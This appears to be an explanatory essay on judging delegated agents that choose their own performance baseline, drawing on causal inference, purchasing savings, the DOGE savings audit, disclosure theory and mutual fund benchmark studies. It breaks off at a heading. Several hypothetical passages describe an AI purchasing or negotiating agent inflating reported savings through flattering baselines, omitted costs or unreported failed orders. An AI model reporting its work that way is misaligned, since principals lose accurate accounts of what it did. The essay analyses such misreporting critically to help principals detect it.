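# Judging a delegated agent's performance when the agent chooses its own benchmark

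## Outcome, baseline and value added

Economists call a person or organisation that delegates a task the principal, and the person, firm or AI system that does the task and reports on it the agent. For example, a saver is the principal when a manager invests the savings, and so is a company when it lets an AI system order its stationery. The principal and agent can want different things, and the agent usually knows more about the work. Economists call this the principal–agent problem.

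Neither the principal nor the agent knows how the task would have gone without the agent. The principal sees the outcome, such as a price paid or a return earned. Whether the agent deserves credit for it depends on how it compares with a baseline, which the agent often supplies along with the result.

The counterfactual is what would have happened if the principal had not used the agent. Value added is the outcome minus the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so performance reports use another figure in its place, called the baseline. A baseline is a benchmark if the parties name it in advance or custom supplies it. Examples are the share index against which a fund manager reports returns and the test set on which a developer scores an AI model. Principals want to know the value added, but they receive the reported gain, which is the outcome as the agent reports it minus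 the baseline the agent uses.

### One outcome on record, the other missing

A single task at a given time has two possible outcomes, Y(with agent) and Y(without agent), and value added is Y(with agent) − Y(without agent). Statisticians call the pair potential outcomes because either could still happen until the principal decides. After that, only one can ever be observed. Holland (1986), building on the work of fellow statistician Donald Rubin, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. In Holland's example, a fourth grader spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. The school can test the child at the end of the year, but even a better test could not show what the same child would have scored after a year of the standard programme.

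The missing outcome sometimes seems obvious, as when someone flicks a switch, sees the light come on and feels sure that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. Holland pointed out that this confidence depends on assuming the light stays off when nobody touches the switch. If it had been going on and off by itself all evening, the person would no longer be sure. Much delegated work is like that flickering light, since prices and markets move whether or not anyone has hired an agent.

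Holland describes two general ways around the problem. One is to assume that nothing relevant has changed since an earlier measurement and use that measurement in place of the missing outcome. The other is to estimate an average effect by comparing the average outcome of cases that get the treatment with that of cases that do not. A principal can do this with a holdout, a randomly chosen set of cases that the agent does not handle. Both approaches rely on assumptions that Holland calls untestable. An average effect also doesn't show what happened in a single case. A company may learn that its purchasing agent saves 2% per order on average without learning whether it saved anything on a particular order.

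The World Bank's *Impact Evaluation in Practice*, a handbook for people who evaluate public programmes, illustrates the ideal comparison with a "perfect clone". A boy who gets $12 of extra pocket money eats six candies, and his clone, who doesn't get the money, eats four, so the money caused the boy to eat two more. Real participants have no clones, so evaluators look for a comparison group that resembles them in everything except the programme. Evaluators often use "baseline" for a measurement taken before a programme starts, but here it means any figure that stands in for the counterfactual.

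### One purchase, several savings

A company asks an agent to buy a year's supplies, and the agent pays $98,000. The supplier's list price was $120,000, and the company paid $104,000 for the same goods last year. If the company had used its usual process, in which a clerk phones the known suppliers, it would have paid $100,000 this year. The example assumes this last figure, which no one would have in practice.

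| Baseline | Amount | Reported saving | Excess over value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price | $120,000 | $22,000 | $20,000 |
| Last year's price | $104,000 | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| Usual process (the counterfactual) | $100,000 | $2,000 | $0 |

The agent can truthfully say that it paid $22,000 less than list price, or $6,000 less than last year, but its value added is $2,000. If the company pays a 10% commission on savings from list price, the agent receives $2,200, and the company is $200 worse off than if the clerk had done the job.

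List price can still be the right baseline. Holland stresses that the effect of a cause is always relative to some other cause. A company with no clerk would have ordered from the catalogue and paid $120,000, so for that company the same agent doing the same work adds $22,000. The right comparison therefore depends on what the principal would have done otherwise, which the agent may not know and the principal may never have written down.

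Real purchasing offices use a list of baselines much like the one in the table. ASU's *Cost savings and cost avoidance calculations* (2021), a guidance sheet from Arizona State University's purchasing office, allows savings to be measured from the last price paid, the last price adjusted for inflation, the average of the losing bids, or the second-placed bid alone. Each baseline has conditions, but they overlap, so an order with several bids and a recent earlier purchase qualifies for more than one. Suppose the agent's $98,000 was the winning bid and the losing bids were $101,000 and $115,000. The saving is $3,000 measured from the second-placed bid and $10,000 measured from the average of the losing bids. ASU describes that average as what the buyer "would have paid with other suppliers", but a buyer who normally takes the cheapest acceptable offer would not have paid the average.

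A report can also leave out the baseline. Amazon's AI shopping assistant, Alexa for Shopping (called Rufus until May 2026), can buy an item once its price drops to a target the customer has set. Amazon says customers who use this feature are "saving on average 20% per purchase", without saying what the 20% is measured against. The baseline could be the list price, the price on the day the customer set the target, or an average over the past 90 days. Any of these could differ from what the customer would have paid, and a customer who would otherwise have bought nothing has not saved money.

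### Splitting the error in two

Where more is better, as with a salary or an investment return, the gap between reported gain and value added comes apart neatly:

reported gain − value added = (reported outcome − true outcome) + (counterfactual − baseline)

The reported gain is the reported outcome minus the baseline, and the value added is the true outcome minus the counterfactual, which is the outcome without the agent. The gap between them is therefore the amount by which the agent overstates the outcome, plus the amount by which the baseline falls below the counterfactual. Suppose an agent negotiates a salary and reports $83,000, including a $3,000 bonus that the employer has not promised. The agent measures from the opening offer of $70,000, though the candidate would have negotiated $76,000 alone. The reported gain is $13,000 and the value added is $4,000. Of the $9,000 difference,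 $3,000 comes from counting the bonus and $6,000 from using the opening offer as the baseline.

For costs, where less is better, the signs turn:

reported saving − true saving = (true cost − reported cost) + (baseline − counterfactual)

In the supplies example, suppose the agent's $98,000 left out $1,500 for delivery, which the clerk's $100,000 would have covered. The true cost was then $99,500, and the agent added only $500. A report of $6,000 saved since last year would overstate the value added by $5,500. Of that, $1,500 is an error in the outcome, from leaving out delivery, and $4,000 is an error in the baseline, from using last year's cost instead of the clerk's.

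A baseline flatters the agent when it is low for a salary negotiation or high for a purchase, so anyone who checks many kinds of task has to keep track of the direction for each. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that bargain on a user's behalf, covers 18 kinds of negotiation. The user wants a higher figure in 12 of them and a lower one in six. Rent is in both groups, since a user renewing a lease as a tenant wants it low and a user subletting a room wants it high.

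Either bracket can also be negative. The World Bank handbook gives the example of farmers who harvested 1,000 kilograms of rice per hectare before a loan scheme and 1,100 the year after. Compared with the year before, the scheme appears to have added 100 kilograms. But if there was a drought in the second year, the harvest without loans would have been below 1,000, and the scheme added more than 100. If the weather improved, it added less. The handbook calls the earlier harvest a "counterfeit" counterfactual for this reason. Because the brackets are added together, their errors can cancel, so a total close to the truth is no evidence that its parts are accurate.

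The two brackets need different kinds of checking. The principal can verify what the agent paid from an invoice or a bank statement. No document contains the counterfactual, so a principal who doubts the baseline can only estimate a better one. It helps if the baseline is independent, meaning that the agent cannot choose or alter its method or data. But an independent baseline can still be wrong. If the company insists on using last year's price from its own ledger, the baseline is $4,000 off even though the agent had no influence over it.

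### Cases that never reach the principal

So far the principal has seen every order. An agent that handles ten orders might pay $2,000 less than the clerk would have on each of six, and $4,000 more on each of the other four. Suppose it reports only the six, with accurate costs and the clerk's price as the baseline. Both brackets are then zero for every reported order. A reader would credit the agent with saving $12,000, but the company has lost $4,000 over all ten.

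This third error comes from which cases the report includes. It equals the average value added over the cases shown minus the average over all cases, which here is $2,000 minus −$400, or $2,400 an order. It adds to any errors from false outcomes and flattering baselines in the cases shown. Selective reporting means choosing which results, runs or comparisons to show because of how they turned out. Records of failed cases can also drop out of the data without anyone choosing to omit them, and the resulting error is called survivorship bias. Gaps unrelated to results do much less harm, since a random sample of orders gives the right average apart from chance.

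The shopping assistant may have the same problem, because an average "per purchase" covers only completed orders. It would leave out a customer who waited three months for a target price that never came, then gave up and paid more elsewhere.

### All three errors on one web page

In January 2025 the US president set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to cut federal spending. From February, DOGE published its own savings figures on a web page called the Wall of Receipts, which by July 2026 listed $110 billion in savings from ended contracts, grants and leases. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, reviewed the entries. Its report *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) documents instances of every error described above.

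Some of the outcomes DOGE reported were false. Its page listed $1.7 billion saved on an IT contract for military hospitals and clinics, although DOGE had agreed with defence officials to leave the contract alone and nothing had been cut from it. The page also gave a total of $113 million for leases, but the individual entries added up to $53.5 million.

Other entries had a true outcome but a bad baseline. Of the 264 leases on the page, 108 were already on their way to termination before DOGE existed, so any that ended would have ended anyway. For contracts, DOGE's stated method was to take the ceiling, the most the government could spend if it took up every option, and subtract what it had already committed. Agencies often spend far less than the ceiling. When the page claimed $52.2 billion in savings from cancelled contracts, Nat Malkus of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning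 think tank, examined the actual effects of the cancellations instead of relying on the ceilings and told CBS News that the figure was closer to $17.8 billion.

The Department of Homeland Security also used ceilings, and reported $10.5 billion in "potential cost avoidance" from its 2025 terminations. GAO's *DHS 2025 Contract Terminations* found that a net $92 million was released from the terminated contracts. It also found that the department had spent $1.7 billion in one year meeting the same IT needs through other contracts. The $92 million is not the value added either, because it excludes later spending that the terminations may have prevented. According to GAO, it is unknown how much the department would have spent without the terminations.

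The savings on the page also leave out the cost of a failed lease termination. The government sent termination notices for 679 leases and later withdrew many of them, but one building owner refused the withdrawal. The government had to sign a new lease at over $1.5 million more a year, fixed for five years. Other omissions may have understated DOGE's savings. GAO looked closely at four contracts for which the page claimed no savings, and on two of them agencies had taken steps that may have saved money.

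### Good faith and flattery

Suppose two purchasing agents each pay $98,000 and report saving $6,000 against last year's price of $104,000. One uses that baseline because a company manual prescribes it, and has never thought about the choice. The other worked out that the clerk would have paid $100,000, thought a $2,000 saving looked too small, and searched for a higher baseline. In both reports the baseline exceeds the counterfactual by $4,000, so a principal who wants the right figure subtracts $4,000 from each reported saving. Motive matters for other decisions, such as whether to hire the agent again.

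It may also be hard to establish, even for the agent. When American teachers' unions and school boards negotiate pay, they argue from salaries in "comparable" districts. Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996), in *Choosing the Wrong Pond*, tested whether unions list better-paid districts than boards do, and whether strikes are more common where the gap between the two lists is larger. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, reviewed fieldwork on such talks in Pennsylvania together with laboratory experiments, and concluded that people's judgments of fairness favour their own side because they evaluate information selectively. Someone who weighs evidence this way can put forward a flattering comparison and sincerely think it fair.

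GAO asked DOGE whether it knew of problems with its data and how it had calculated its savings, but DOGE did not reply. The auditors could still remove the 108 leases from the total.

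## What changes when the agent picks the comparison

An agent's results depend on luck as well as the agent's work. If the price of copper falls by 6%, an agent who buys copper wire will probably pay less than last year, even without buying more skillfully. A principal who knows what other buyers paid can separate the agent's contribution from the fall in the market, and economists have long advised principals to make such comparisons. In the models behind that advice, however, the agent cannot influence which buyers the principal sees.

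### How a comparison removes luck

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asked when a principal should base an agent's pay on anything besides the payoff. The principal sees the payoff, which depends on both effort and chance, but does not see the effort. Holmström showed that an additional signal is valuable exactly when it gives information about the agent's effort that the payoff does not, a result economists call the informativeness principle. Let f(x, y; a) be the probability of payoff x and signal y when the agent's effort is a. If f factors into g(x, y) · h(x, a), the signal is worthless, because y gives no further information about a once x is known. Otherwise, a contract that uses y can make both sides better off, however noisy y is, as long as y costs nothing to obtain.

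In Holmström's example, a repairman's pay depends on how long a machine runs before it breaks down, but the machine has a part he does not look after. If the principal can find out which part failed, the best contract pays the repairman more when it was that one. By contrast, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016) describes a householder whose precautions affect whether a burglar gets in but not how much damage follows. The insurer can't learn anything about the precautions from the size of the loss, so it should charge a fixed deductible and pay the rest. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb) reports that economists believe the principle to be the most robust result in this field. Researchers have used it to judge chief executives' pay by looking for informative signals that the contracts leave out.

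Other agents' results can be such a signal. Suppose each buyer's saving is the sum of skill, a market movement that all buyers share, and the buyer's own luck. Subtracting one buyer's saving from another's cancels the market movement. Economists call this relative performance evaluation. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmström (1982) concluded that it is useful only for the information it extracts: "Competition per se is worthless." In his 2016 lecture, however, he warned that colleagues may stop cooperating, or collude, if their employer compares them with one another.

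A calculation shows both the benefit and how the agent's choice can eliminate it. Suppose the standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) is 4 percentage points for market movements and 3 points for each buyer's luck. The agent is exactly as skilled as each of ten comparable buyers, so an accurate comparison would show no difference. The last column of the table gives the root-mean-square error, which includes both consistent bias and random scatter.

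| What the principal compares the agent with | Average error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's price | 0 | 5.0 points |
| One buyer, named in advance | 0 | 4.2 points |
| The average of ten buyers | 0 | 3.1 points |
| The worst of ten buyers, picked by the agent afterwards | 4.6 points in the agent's favour | 5.8 points |

No comparison can remove the 3 points that come from the agent's own luck. Averaging ten buyers removes nearly everything else. But if the agent picks which buyer to be compared with after seeing what they all paid, the principal would have done better using last year's price as the comparison.

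For example, in a year when copper falls 6%, the ten buyers might pay between 1% and 11% less than the year before, with an average of 6%, while the agent pays 5% less. The agent did one point worse than the average buyer, but it can report that it beat a comparable company by four points by naming the one that paid only 1% less. That comparison removes the effect of the falling market but introduces the effect of the other buyer's bad luck.

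Even an honest comparison is not always worth making. Nalebuff and Stiglitz showed in *Prizes and incentives* that pay based on relative performance is preferable when uncertainty in the shared environment is large. If market movements here had a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 4, the error from using last year's price would be 3.6 points, and comparing the agent with a single buyer would raise it to 4.2.

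### The most flattering of several baselines

The same arithmetic applies to any set of baselines. Suppose an agent could use k equally defensible baselines. Each differs from the counterfactual by an error, and these errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the reported outcome is correct, the reported gain against a baseline is the value added plus that baseline's error, counted as positive when it makes the agent look better. An agent that picks the most favorable comparison therefore adds the largest of the k errors to its reported gain.

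The largest error is below a given level only if all k of them are. If F(x) is the chance that one error is below x, the chance for the largest is F(x) multiplied by itself k times, or F(x)ᵏ. The average of that distribution is the inflation from choice:

average inflation = σ × ∫ x · k · φ(x) · Φ(x)ᵏ⁻¹ dx

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ is the share of the curve that lies below x.

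| Baselines to choose from | Average inflation | If σ is $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | $1,100 |
| 5 | 1.16σ | $2,300 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | $3,100 |
| 20 | 1.87σ | $3,700 |
| 100 | 2.51σ | $5,000 |

The agent that paid $98,000 for supplies a clerk would have bought for $100,000 saved $2,000. If it can choose the highest of ten baselines scattered around $100,000 with a standard deviation of $2,000, it will report an average saving of $5,100. An agent that paid $100,000 and saved nothing would report an average of $3,100.

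Each of the ten baselines would be right on average if the agent always used it. A principal who audits only the chosen baseline will find a reasonable method and accurate data. To detect a biased choice, the audit would have to cover the baselines the agent left out.

Inflation grows slowly with the number of baselines but in direct proportion to σ. Cutting the list from 20 to 10 reduces inflation by less than a fifth, while halving the errors cuts it by half. One inaccurate baseline can therefore add more inflation than several accurate ones. If an agent has one baseline whose errors have standard deviation σ and gains a second that is just as accurate, the average inflation is 0.56σ. If the second baseline's errors are three times as large, the average inflation is 1.26σ, which is more than five accurate baselines would produce.

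Real baselines often share their errors, which reduces how much the agent can gain by choosing among them. An unusual last purchase, for example, distorts both the last price paid and the same price adjusted for inflation. Suppose each pair of errors has correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Each error then consists of a part common to all the baselines, with variance ρσ², and a separate part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The common part is the same whichever baseline the agent picks, so the inflation in its measured performance shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). For ten baselines, it falls from 1.54σ to 1.09σ at a correlation of 0.5, to 0.77σ at 0.75 and to 0.49σ at 0.9.

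Averaging baselines does not remove an error they all share. Ten baselines that all rely on prices from before a shortage will agree closely and give the agent little room for choice, but they will all be wrong. If their errors were independent, each with standard deviation σ, the error of their average would have a standard deviation of only 0.32σ.

### Choosing before the outcome and after it

The table covers the case where the agent chooses after seeing how every comparison turns out. If it must choose beforehand and has no idea which baseline will err in its favour, its choice is no better than a random draw. The baseline it names may still be wrong by about σ in a given year, but the errors average to zero over many tasks.

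Agents usually have some idea beforehand of which baselines will be easy to beat, though. A buyer knows that list prices run high every year, and a fund manager may know before naming an index that it will be easy to beat. Each baseline's error then has a predictable part, which the agent can exploit in advance, and an unpredictable part, which it can exploit only afterwards. If half of the variance of ten baselines' errors is predictable, an agent that chooses in advance inflates its gain by 1.09σ on average, compared with 1.54σ if it waits. If a quarter is predictable, choosing in advance inflates the gain by 0.77σ on average. Making the agent choose early therefore protects the principal well against lucky comparisons but poorly against baselines with a known bias, which the principal has to examine directly.

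The agent also has to choose a single baseline. If it names five in January and quotes one of them in December, it has made its choice after its results were known.

### Why a sceptical principal might need no protection

Some economists have argued that none of this should mislead a principal who thinks clearly. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a box that could hold anything from zero to 100 apples. If the seller says nothing, buyers can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", buyers can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Buyers assume the worst that is consistent with the statement, so the seller does best to state the exact number. Milgrom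 (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, similarly concluded that buyers infer that any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable to the product.

The argument needs four premises:

1. The seller can be vague or silent but cannot lie.
2. Explaining the facts and checking them cost next to nothing, as with counting apples.
3. The buyers know that the seller knows the number.
4. The buyers know that the seller wants a high price, and they work out why the seller did not say more.

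An agent with ten baselines is in a similar position to the seller with the box of apples. Suppose the principal knows that the agent has calculated its saving against all ten, but the agent shows only the best figure. The principal assumes that the other nine are as bad as they could be. The agent therefore gains by showing its second-best figure, which is better than the principal assumed, then its third-best, and so on until it has nothing to gain by hiding the rest. The principal can then average all ten, which removes the inflation caused by the agent's choice of baseline.

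Checking is easy in this version because the principal can redo each subtraction, but nobody can verify the value added, which is what the principal really wants to know. Grossman's answer for qualities that are too difficult to verify is that the seller can offer a warranty against something buyers will be able to observe. For example, a carmaker can offer a warranty against breakdowns, which buyers will notice even though they can't easily inspect how well the car was built. An agent could similarly guarantee that goods will arrive on time, but no later event would show whether a warranty on value added had been met.

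### When the principal does not know what the agent has

The third premise is the weak one. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) sought to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without harming the business. One of Dye's explanations is that investors do not know whether the manager has a forecast, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news.

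Grossman's apple example shows how much this matters. Suppose a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from zero to 100, and half of all sellers have never counted theirs. A silent seller may be hiding a low count or may not know the count, and uncounted boxes hold 50 apples on average. Buyers who reason correctly will treat a silent seller's box as holding about 41. Sellers who have counted more than 41 will announce the number, and those who have counted fewer will keep quiet and be paid as if they had 41. If only one seller in ten has not counted, the cut-off falls to 24. Even if only one in a hundred has not counted, sellers who know they have fewer than nine apples still gain by staying silent.

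Sellers therefore gain less from hiding information as buyers learn more about what sellers know, but a little doubt among buyers is enough for some hiding to continue. Dye derived a similar result for companies in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*. The more likely investors are to know whether a firm has received information, the lower the cut-off above which the firm discloses it. In *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023) studied investors who have private information and again found that the manager discloses only sufficiently good news.

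Most principals are in the position of Dye's investors. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a salesman with a chart on which one model of furnace has a lower lifetime cost, including fuel. Most customers don't know the market well enough to notice which furnaces are missing from the chart. Similarly, a principal who receives a single comparison can't tell whether the agent worked out one or twenty, though with an AI agent the principal can sometimes rerun the task to find out.

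Scepticism alone does not solve this. Suppose half of all agents have only one baseline, and the other half search through twenty and report the most flattering. The average inflation is about 0.93σ. A principal who subtracts that amount from every report will rate the agents with one baseline 0.93σ too low and the agents that searched 0.93σ too high. This correction also gives agents that had only one baseline a reason to start looking for more.

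### The case for letting the agent choose

Forbidding the agent to choose loses useful information, because the agent often knows best what is comparable. It may know that last year's order included a rush fee, or that a rival got a discount for paying early. Suppose nine of ten baselines have errors with a standard deviation of $4,000, the tenth has one of $1,000, and only the agent knows which is which. A principal who picks at random will typically be off by $3,800. An agent that picks the accurate baseline will typically be off by $1,000, but one that picks the most flattering will exaggerate its performance by about $6,000 on average. If the errors are independent, the principal can do nearly as well as the honest agent by averaging all ten, which gives a typical error of $1,200. The agent's knowledge therefore helps most when the other nine baselines share a mistake that averaging cannot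 remove. A principal can keep much of that benefit by asking the agent to nominate a baseline, with reasons, before the work starts.

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) argues that evidence the agent has selected for its own benefit can be better than evidence drawn at random. It compares an evaluator who sees a fixed number of random results with one who sees the same number, chosen as the best of a larger set. In the agrégation, the French competition for teaching posts, for example, candidates draw two subjects and speak on whichever they prefer. The examiner knows this and expects a better performance than on a subject drawn at random. Whether the choice helps the examiner depends on how well the chosen performance separates strong candidates from weak ones.

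If errors are normally distributed, the best of ten results separates agents better than a single random result does. The best of ten is too high by 1.54σ on average, but an evaluator who knows that there were ten can subtract this. The remaining error has a standard deviation of 0.59σ, compared with σ for a single random result, because the bell curve thins out so fast at the top that the best results bunch together. In the copper example, a principal who knew that the agent had named the worst of ten buyers could subtract 4.6 points, and the typical error would then be 3.5 points, compared with 4.2 for one buyer named in advance.

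The result depends on several conditions, one of which is that very large errors are rare enough (a thin upper tail). If the errors follow an exponential distribution, which thins out more slowly, the best of ten has a standard deviation of 1.24σ and selection makes the evidence worse. Di Tillio and colleagues show that the dividing line is the Gumbel distribution, for which selection raises every result by a constant and leaves the spread unchanged. A set of baselines that includes the occasional wildly inflated list price or contract ceiling may well have an upper tail thick enough for selection to make the evidence worse.

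The evaluator must also fix how many results to look at. When errors are normally distributed, an agent that shows its best result out of ten is helpful, but an agent that shows a result only if it exceeds a threshold is not. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that, with the same errors, such a threshold makes the evidence less informative, and a higher threshold reduces the information further.

The evaluator most needs to know how many results the agent chose from. Slight uncertainty about this number does little harm, but Di Tillio and colleagues warn that greater uncertainty tends to hurt the evaluator. They also consider an evaluator who does not expect selection, and who can gain or lose when the agent picks the better of two results. As the number of results grows, this evaluator ends up accepting every candidate and does no better than someone who decided without evidence. The principal's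 ignorance of this number also defeats the disclosure argument, so the case for letting the agent choose is weakest where the principal most needs protection.

A principal can supply the missing number by agreeing on the list of baselines with the agent and sharing the choice. Di Tillio and colleagues analyse a trial in which each side may strike out the same number of jurors. The prosecution removes the most lenient and the defence the harshest, which leaves the median juror. With normal errors, this juror's opinion is more informative than that of a juror drawn at random. Similarly, if a principal and an agent each struck out two of five baselines, the median would remain. For independent normal errors, it would have no tilt on average and a standard deviation of 0.54σ. This works only if the list is fair, because an agent that supplied all five baselines could have tilted the median too.

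## Fund managers who choose their own index

A mutual fund pools savers' money and employs a manager to invest it. In the United States, the fund must publish its past returns beside those of at least one market index, and the company that runs the fund picks the index. The reported gain is the fund's return minus the index's.

Funds are useful for studying self-chosen benchmarks because their returns are rarely disputed. Anyone can look up what a fund and other indexes returned over the same years, so researchers can replace the fund's chosen index with one that fits it better and see how much the reported gain changes.

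### The return left after market exposure

Share prices rise in more years than they fall, so a manager can usually beat a share index over a long period just by taking more risk. Alpha is the return that remains after allowing for this. The economist Michael Jensen introduced the measure in 1968, and its simplest form is:

alpha = fund return − [safe return + β × (market return − safe return)]

The safe return is what short-term government debt pays. β (beta) is the fund's exposure to the market, so a fund with a β of 1.2 tends to gain or lose 1.2 points for every point the market gains or loses beyond the safe return. Suppose the safe return is 2%, the market returns 10% and this fund returns 11%. The fund beat the market by one point, but a saver who borrowed at the safe rate to get the same exposure from the index would have earned 2% + 1.2 × 8% = 11.6%, so the fund's alpha is 11% − 11.6%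 = −0.6 points.

If the market had lost 10% instead, the same exposure would have caused a 12.4% loss, and the manager would have looked worse against the plain index than they deserved.

Later versions of alpha also subtract the return from other exposures, called factors. Two of the best known are the size of the companies a fund holds and whether it buys "value" or "growth" shares. Value shares are cheap relative to the company's accounts, while growth shares are expensive because buyers expect the company to expand.

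### Dividing the gap among the manager's decisions

Alpha puts the manager's contribution in one number. To see which decisions produced a gap between a fund and its benchmark, analysts use a method named after the investment manager Gary Brinson. For each type of asset, let w be its weight in the fund and W its weight in the benchmark, and let r be the fund's return on that asset and R the index's return. Analysts work out three amounts for each asset and add them up across assets:

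- allocation = (w − W) × R, the effect of holding more or less of an asset than the benchmark does
- selection = W × (r − R), the effect of picking better or worse shares and bonds than the index contains
- interaction = (w − W) × (r − R), the effect of picking well or badly in an asset the fund holds more or less of

Suppose a fund had 70% of its money in shares, which returned 9%, and 30% in bonds, which returned 3%. The share index returned 10% and the bond index 2%. The fund's total return was 7.2%, whichever benchmark its manager chooses.

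| | Benchmark of 60% shares, 40% bonds | Benchmark of 40% shares, 60% bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark return | 6.8% | 5.2% |
| Fund's excess return | 0.4 points | 2.0 points |
| Allocation | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Selection | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Interaction | −0.2 | −0.6 |

Against the more cautious benchmark, the fund's excess return is five times as large, and the manager appears to be a good picker instead of a poor one. The apparent skill improves because the manager picked shares badly and bonds well, and the cautious benchmark gives more weight to bonds. It is positive when the benchmark has less than 50% in shares and negative when it has more. The fund's total return beats any mix of the two with less than 65% in shares.

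Adding selection and interaction together fixes part of this problem, because their sum, w × (r − R), doesn't contain the benchmark's weights. The sum is −0.4 points in both columns, so the picks returned less than the indexes at the weights the manager used. The 1.6-point difference between the columns is all in allocation. To judge allocation, savers have to decide what mix they would have held without this manager.

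### Indexes that do not fit

Sensoy (2009), in *Performance evaluation and self-designated benchmark indexes in the mutual fund industry*, checked whether funds that invest in US shares name an index that suits them. The research firm Morningstar sorts funds by company size and by value or growth. Sensoy counted a fund as mismatched if its usual Morningstar category differed from that of its named index and an index for the fund's own category tracked its returns more closely. Almost a third of the funds were mismatched. Funds that beat their named index took in more money afterwards, even when Sensoy controlled for measures that captured their style better.

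Cremers, Fulkerson and Riley (2021), in *Benchmark Discrepancies and Mutual Fund Performance Evaluation*, searched for the index that overlapped most with each fund's portfolio. If it was not the one in the prospectus, they measured how much the two indexes differed and recorded a discrepancy only when the difference exceeded 60% of holdings. This threshold excludes harmless cases, such as a fund that names the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, but holds a portfolio closer to the index's growth half.

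Cremers and colleagues studied 1,745 funds from 1991 to 2015, and Swedroe (2022) reports their main results in *How funds change benchmarks to flatter their performance*. In 65% of observations, a different index fitted better than the named one. In 37% of those, or about 24% of all observations, the two indexes were more than 60% apart. Funds with a discrepancy beat their named index by 0.17 percentage points a year but trailed the best-fitting index by 1.26. In a 2019 draft, Cremers and colleagues had reported that these funds beat the named index by 0.66 points and trailed the best-fitting one by 0.84. The revision removed most of the apparent outperformance, but the gap between the two comparisons barely changed, from 1.50 points to 1.43.

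The best-fitting indexes carried more risk. Their larger exposures to a range of factors explain about 89% of the difference in returns between the indexes. Some indexes are also easy to beat for mechanical reasons. The Russell 2000, a widely used index of small US companies, returned 9.5% a year from 1994 to 2021, while the S&P SmallCap 600 returned 11.1%. Swedroe blames the Russell's lower return on traders who buy and sell ahead of its scheduled changes. A small-company fund that names the Russell as its benchmark therefore describes itself accurately but has chosen an index that is easier to beat.

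Sensoy found mismatched indexes at roughly a third of funds, and Cremers and colleagues at roughly a quarter, but the two studies mostly identify different funds. When Cremers and colleagues applied both methods to their own sample, only about 22% of the funds flagged by either method were flagged by both. For funds that only their own method flagged, the named index overstated performance by 1.33 percentage points a year. The choice of index made no significant difference to measured performance for funds that only Sensoy's method flagged, so a mismatch in style is weak evidence that a fund's record is inflated.

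The number of mismatches also depends on how much freedom the researcher has in choosing the best-fitting index. *De facto time-varying indices-based benchmarks for mutual fund returns*, by Cheng, Yan and Yan, lets a fund's best-fitting index change from month to month among 17 candidates. It finds far more mismatches than Sensoy, who assigned each fund one index for its whole life. Some of the additional mismatches may be real changes of strategy, and others may be due to chance.

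Even a fund that chooses a suitable index can use an unsuitable version of it. Many funds compare themselves with a version that leaves out dividends, according to research by Samuel Hartzmark and David Solomon described in *On the Role of Benchmarks for Retail Investors* (Eulenberg and Frey, 2025). If the companies in the index pay dividends of 2% a year and the fund counts the dividends it receives, the comparison overstates the fund's performance relative to the index by about two percentage points a year.

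### Whether savers see through it

Cremers and colleagues estimate that when a fund's named index makes its performance look one point better than it was, the fund attracts as much new money as if it had actually done 0.54 points better. So investors partly discount the comparison, and they discount it more the further the named index is from the one that best fits the fund.

Flows of money can't show that the comparison itself persuaded anyone, because a fund with a flattering index may also advertise more. Eulenberg and Frey tested the comparison's effect in an online experiment with 500 people. Each participant saw three years of returns for nine US funds. Some funds appeared alone, some beside a benchmark that had done worse, and some beside one that had done better. The instructions described the benchmarks as large international shares, which are nearly useless for judging the manager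 of a US fund. Participants then forecast each fund's next return and decided how much of 1,000 units of experimental money to put into it, knowing that one of their decisions would earn them a real bonus.

Participants invested about 22 units more when they saw the weaker benchmark than when they saw none. The effect is small, but the benchmark should have had none. The stronger benchmark did not change how much they invested. Oddly, it raised their forecasts for the fund by 0.52 percentage points, more than the 0.21 points from the weaker one, and Eulenberg and Frey could not establish why. The experiment may understate the effect on the public, since 446 of the 946 people who began it failed the attention and comprehension checks and took no further part.

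### Changing the index after the returns are in

A fund that names an ill-fitting index in advance still runs the risk that the index will do well. *Moving the Goalposts?* (Mullally and Rossi, 2025) studies funds that avoid this risk by replacing the index later. US rules let a fund change its index with little justification and required it to show the old one for only a year. After that, the fund could compare its ten-year record with ten years of the new index, even though it had used a different index for most of that time.

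Mullally and Rossi collected index names by hand from prospectuses. In *How Mutual Funds Change Benchmarks to Manipulate Performance*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they report that 1,050 of 2,870 funds changed their indexes at least once between 2006 and 2018, averaging 2.27 changes each. The indexes the funds added had lower past returns than the ones they already used, by 0.83% over one year, 2.39% over five and 4.81% over ten. Without making any trades, a fund that trailed its old index by three percentage points over ten years would lead a typical replacement by almost two.

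Funds were more likely to change their benchmark index if they had performed poorly, charged high fees or sold through brokers, whose customers tend to be less expert. Over the following five years, funds that made a change attracted $70 million more from investors than funds that did not.

### Cheating or competing

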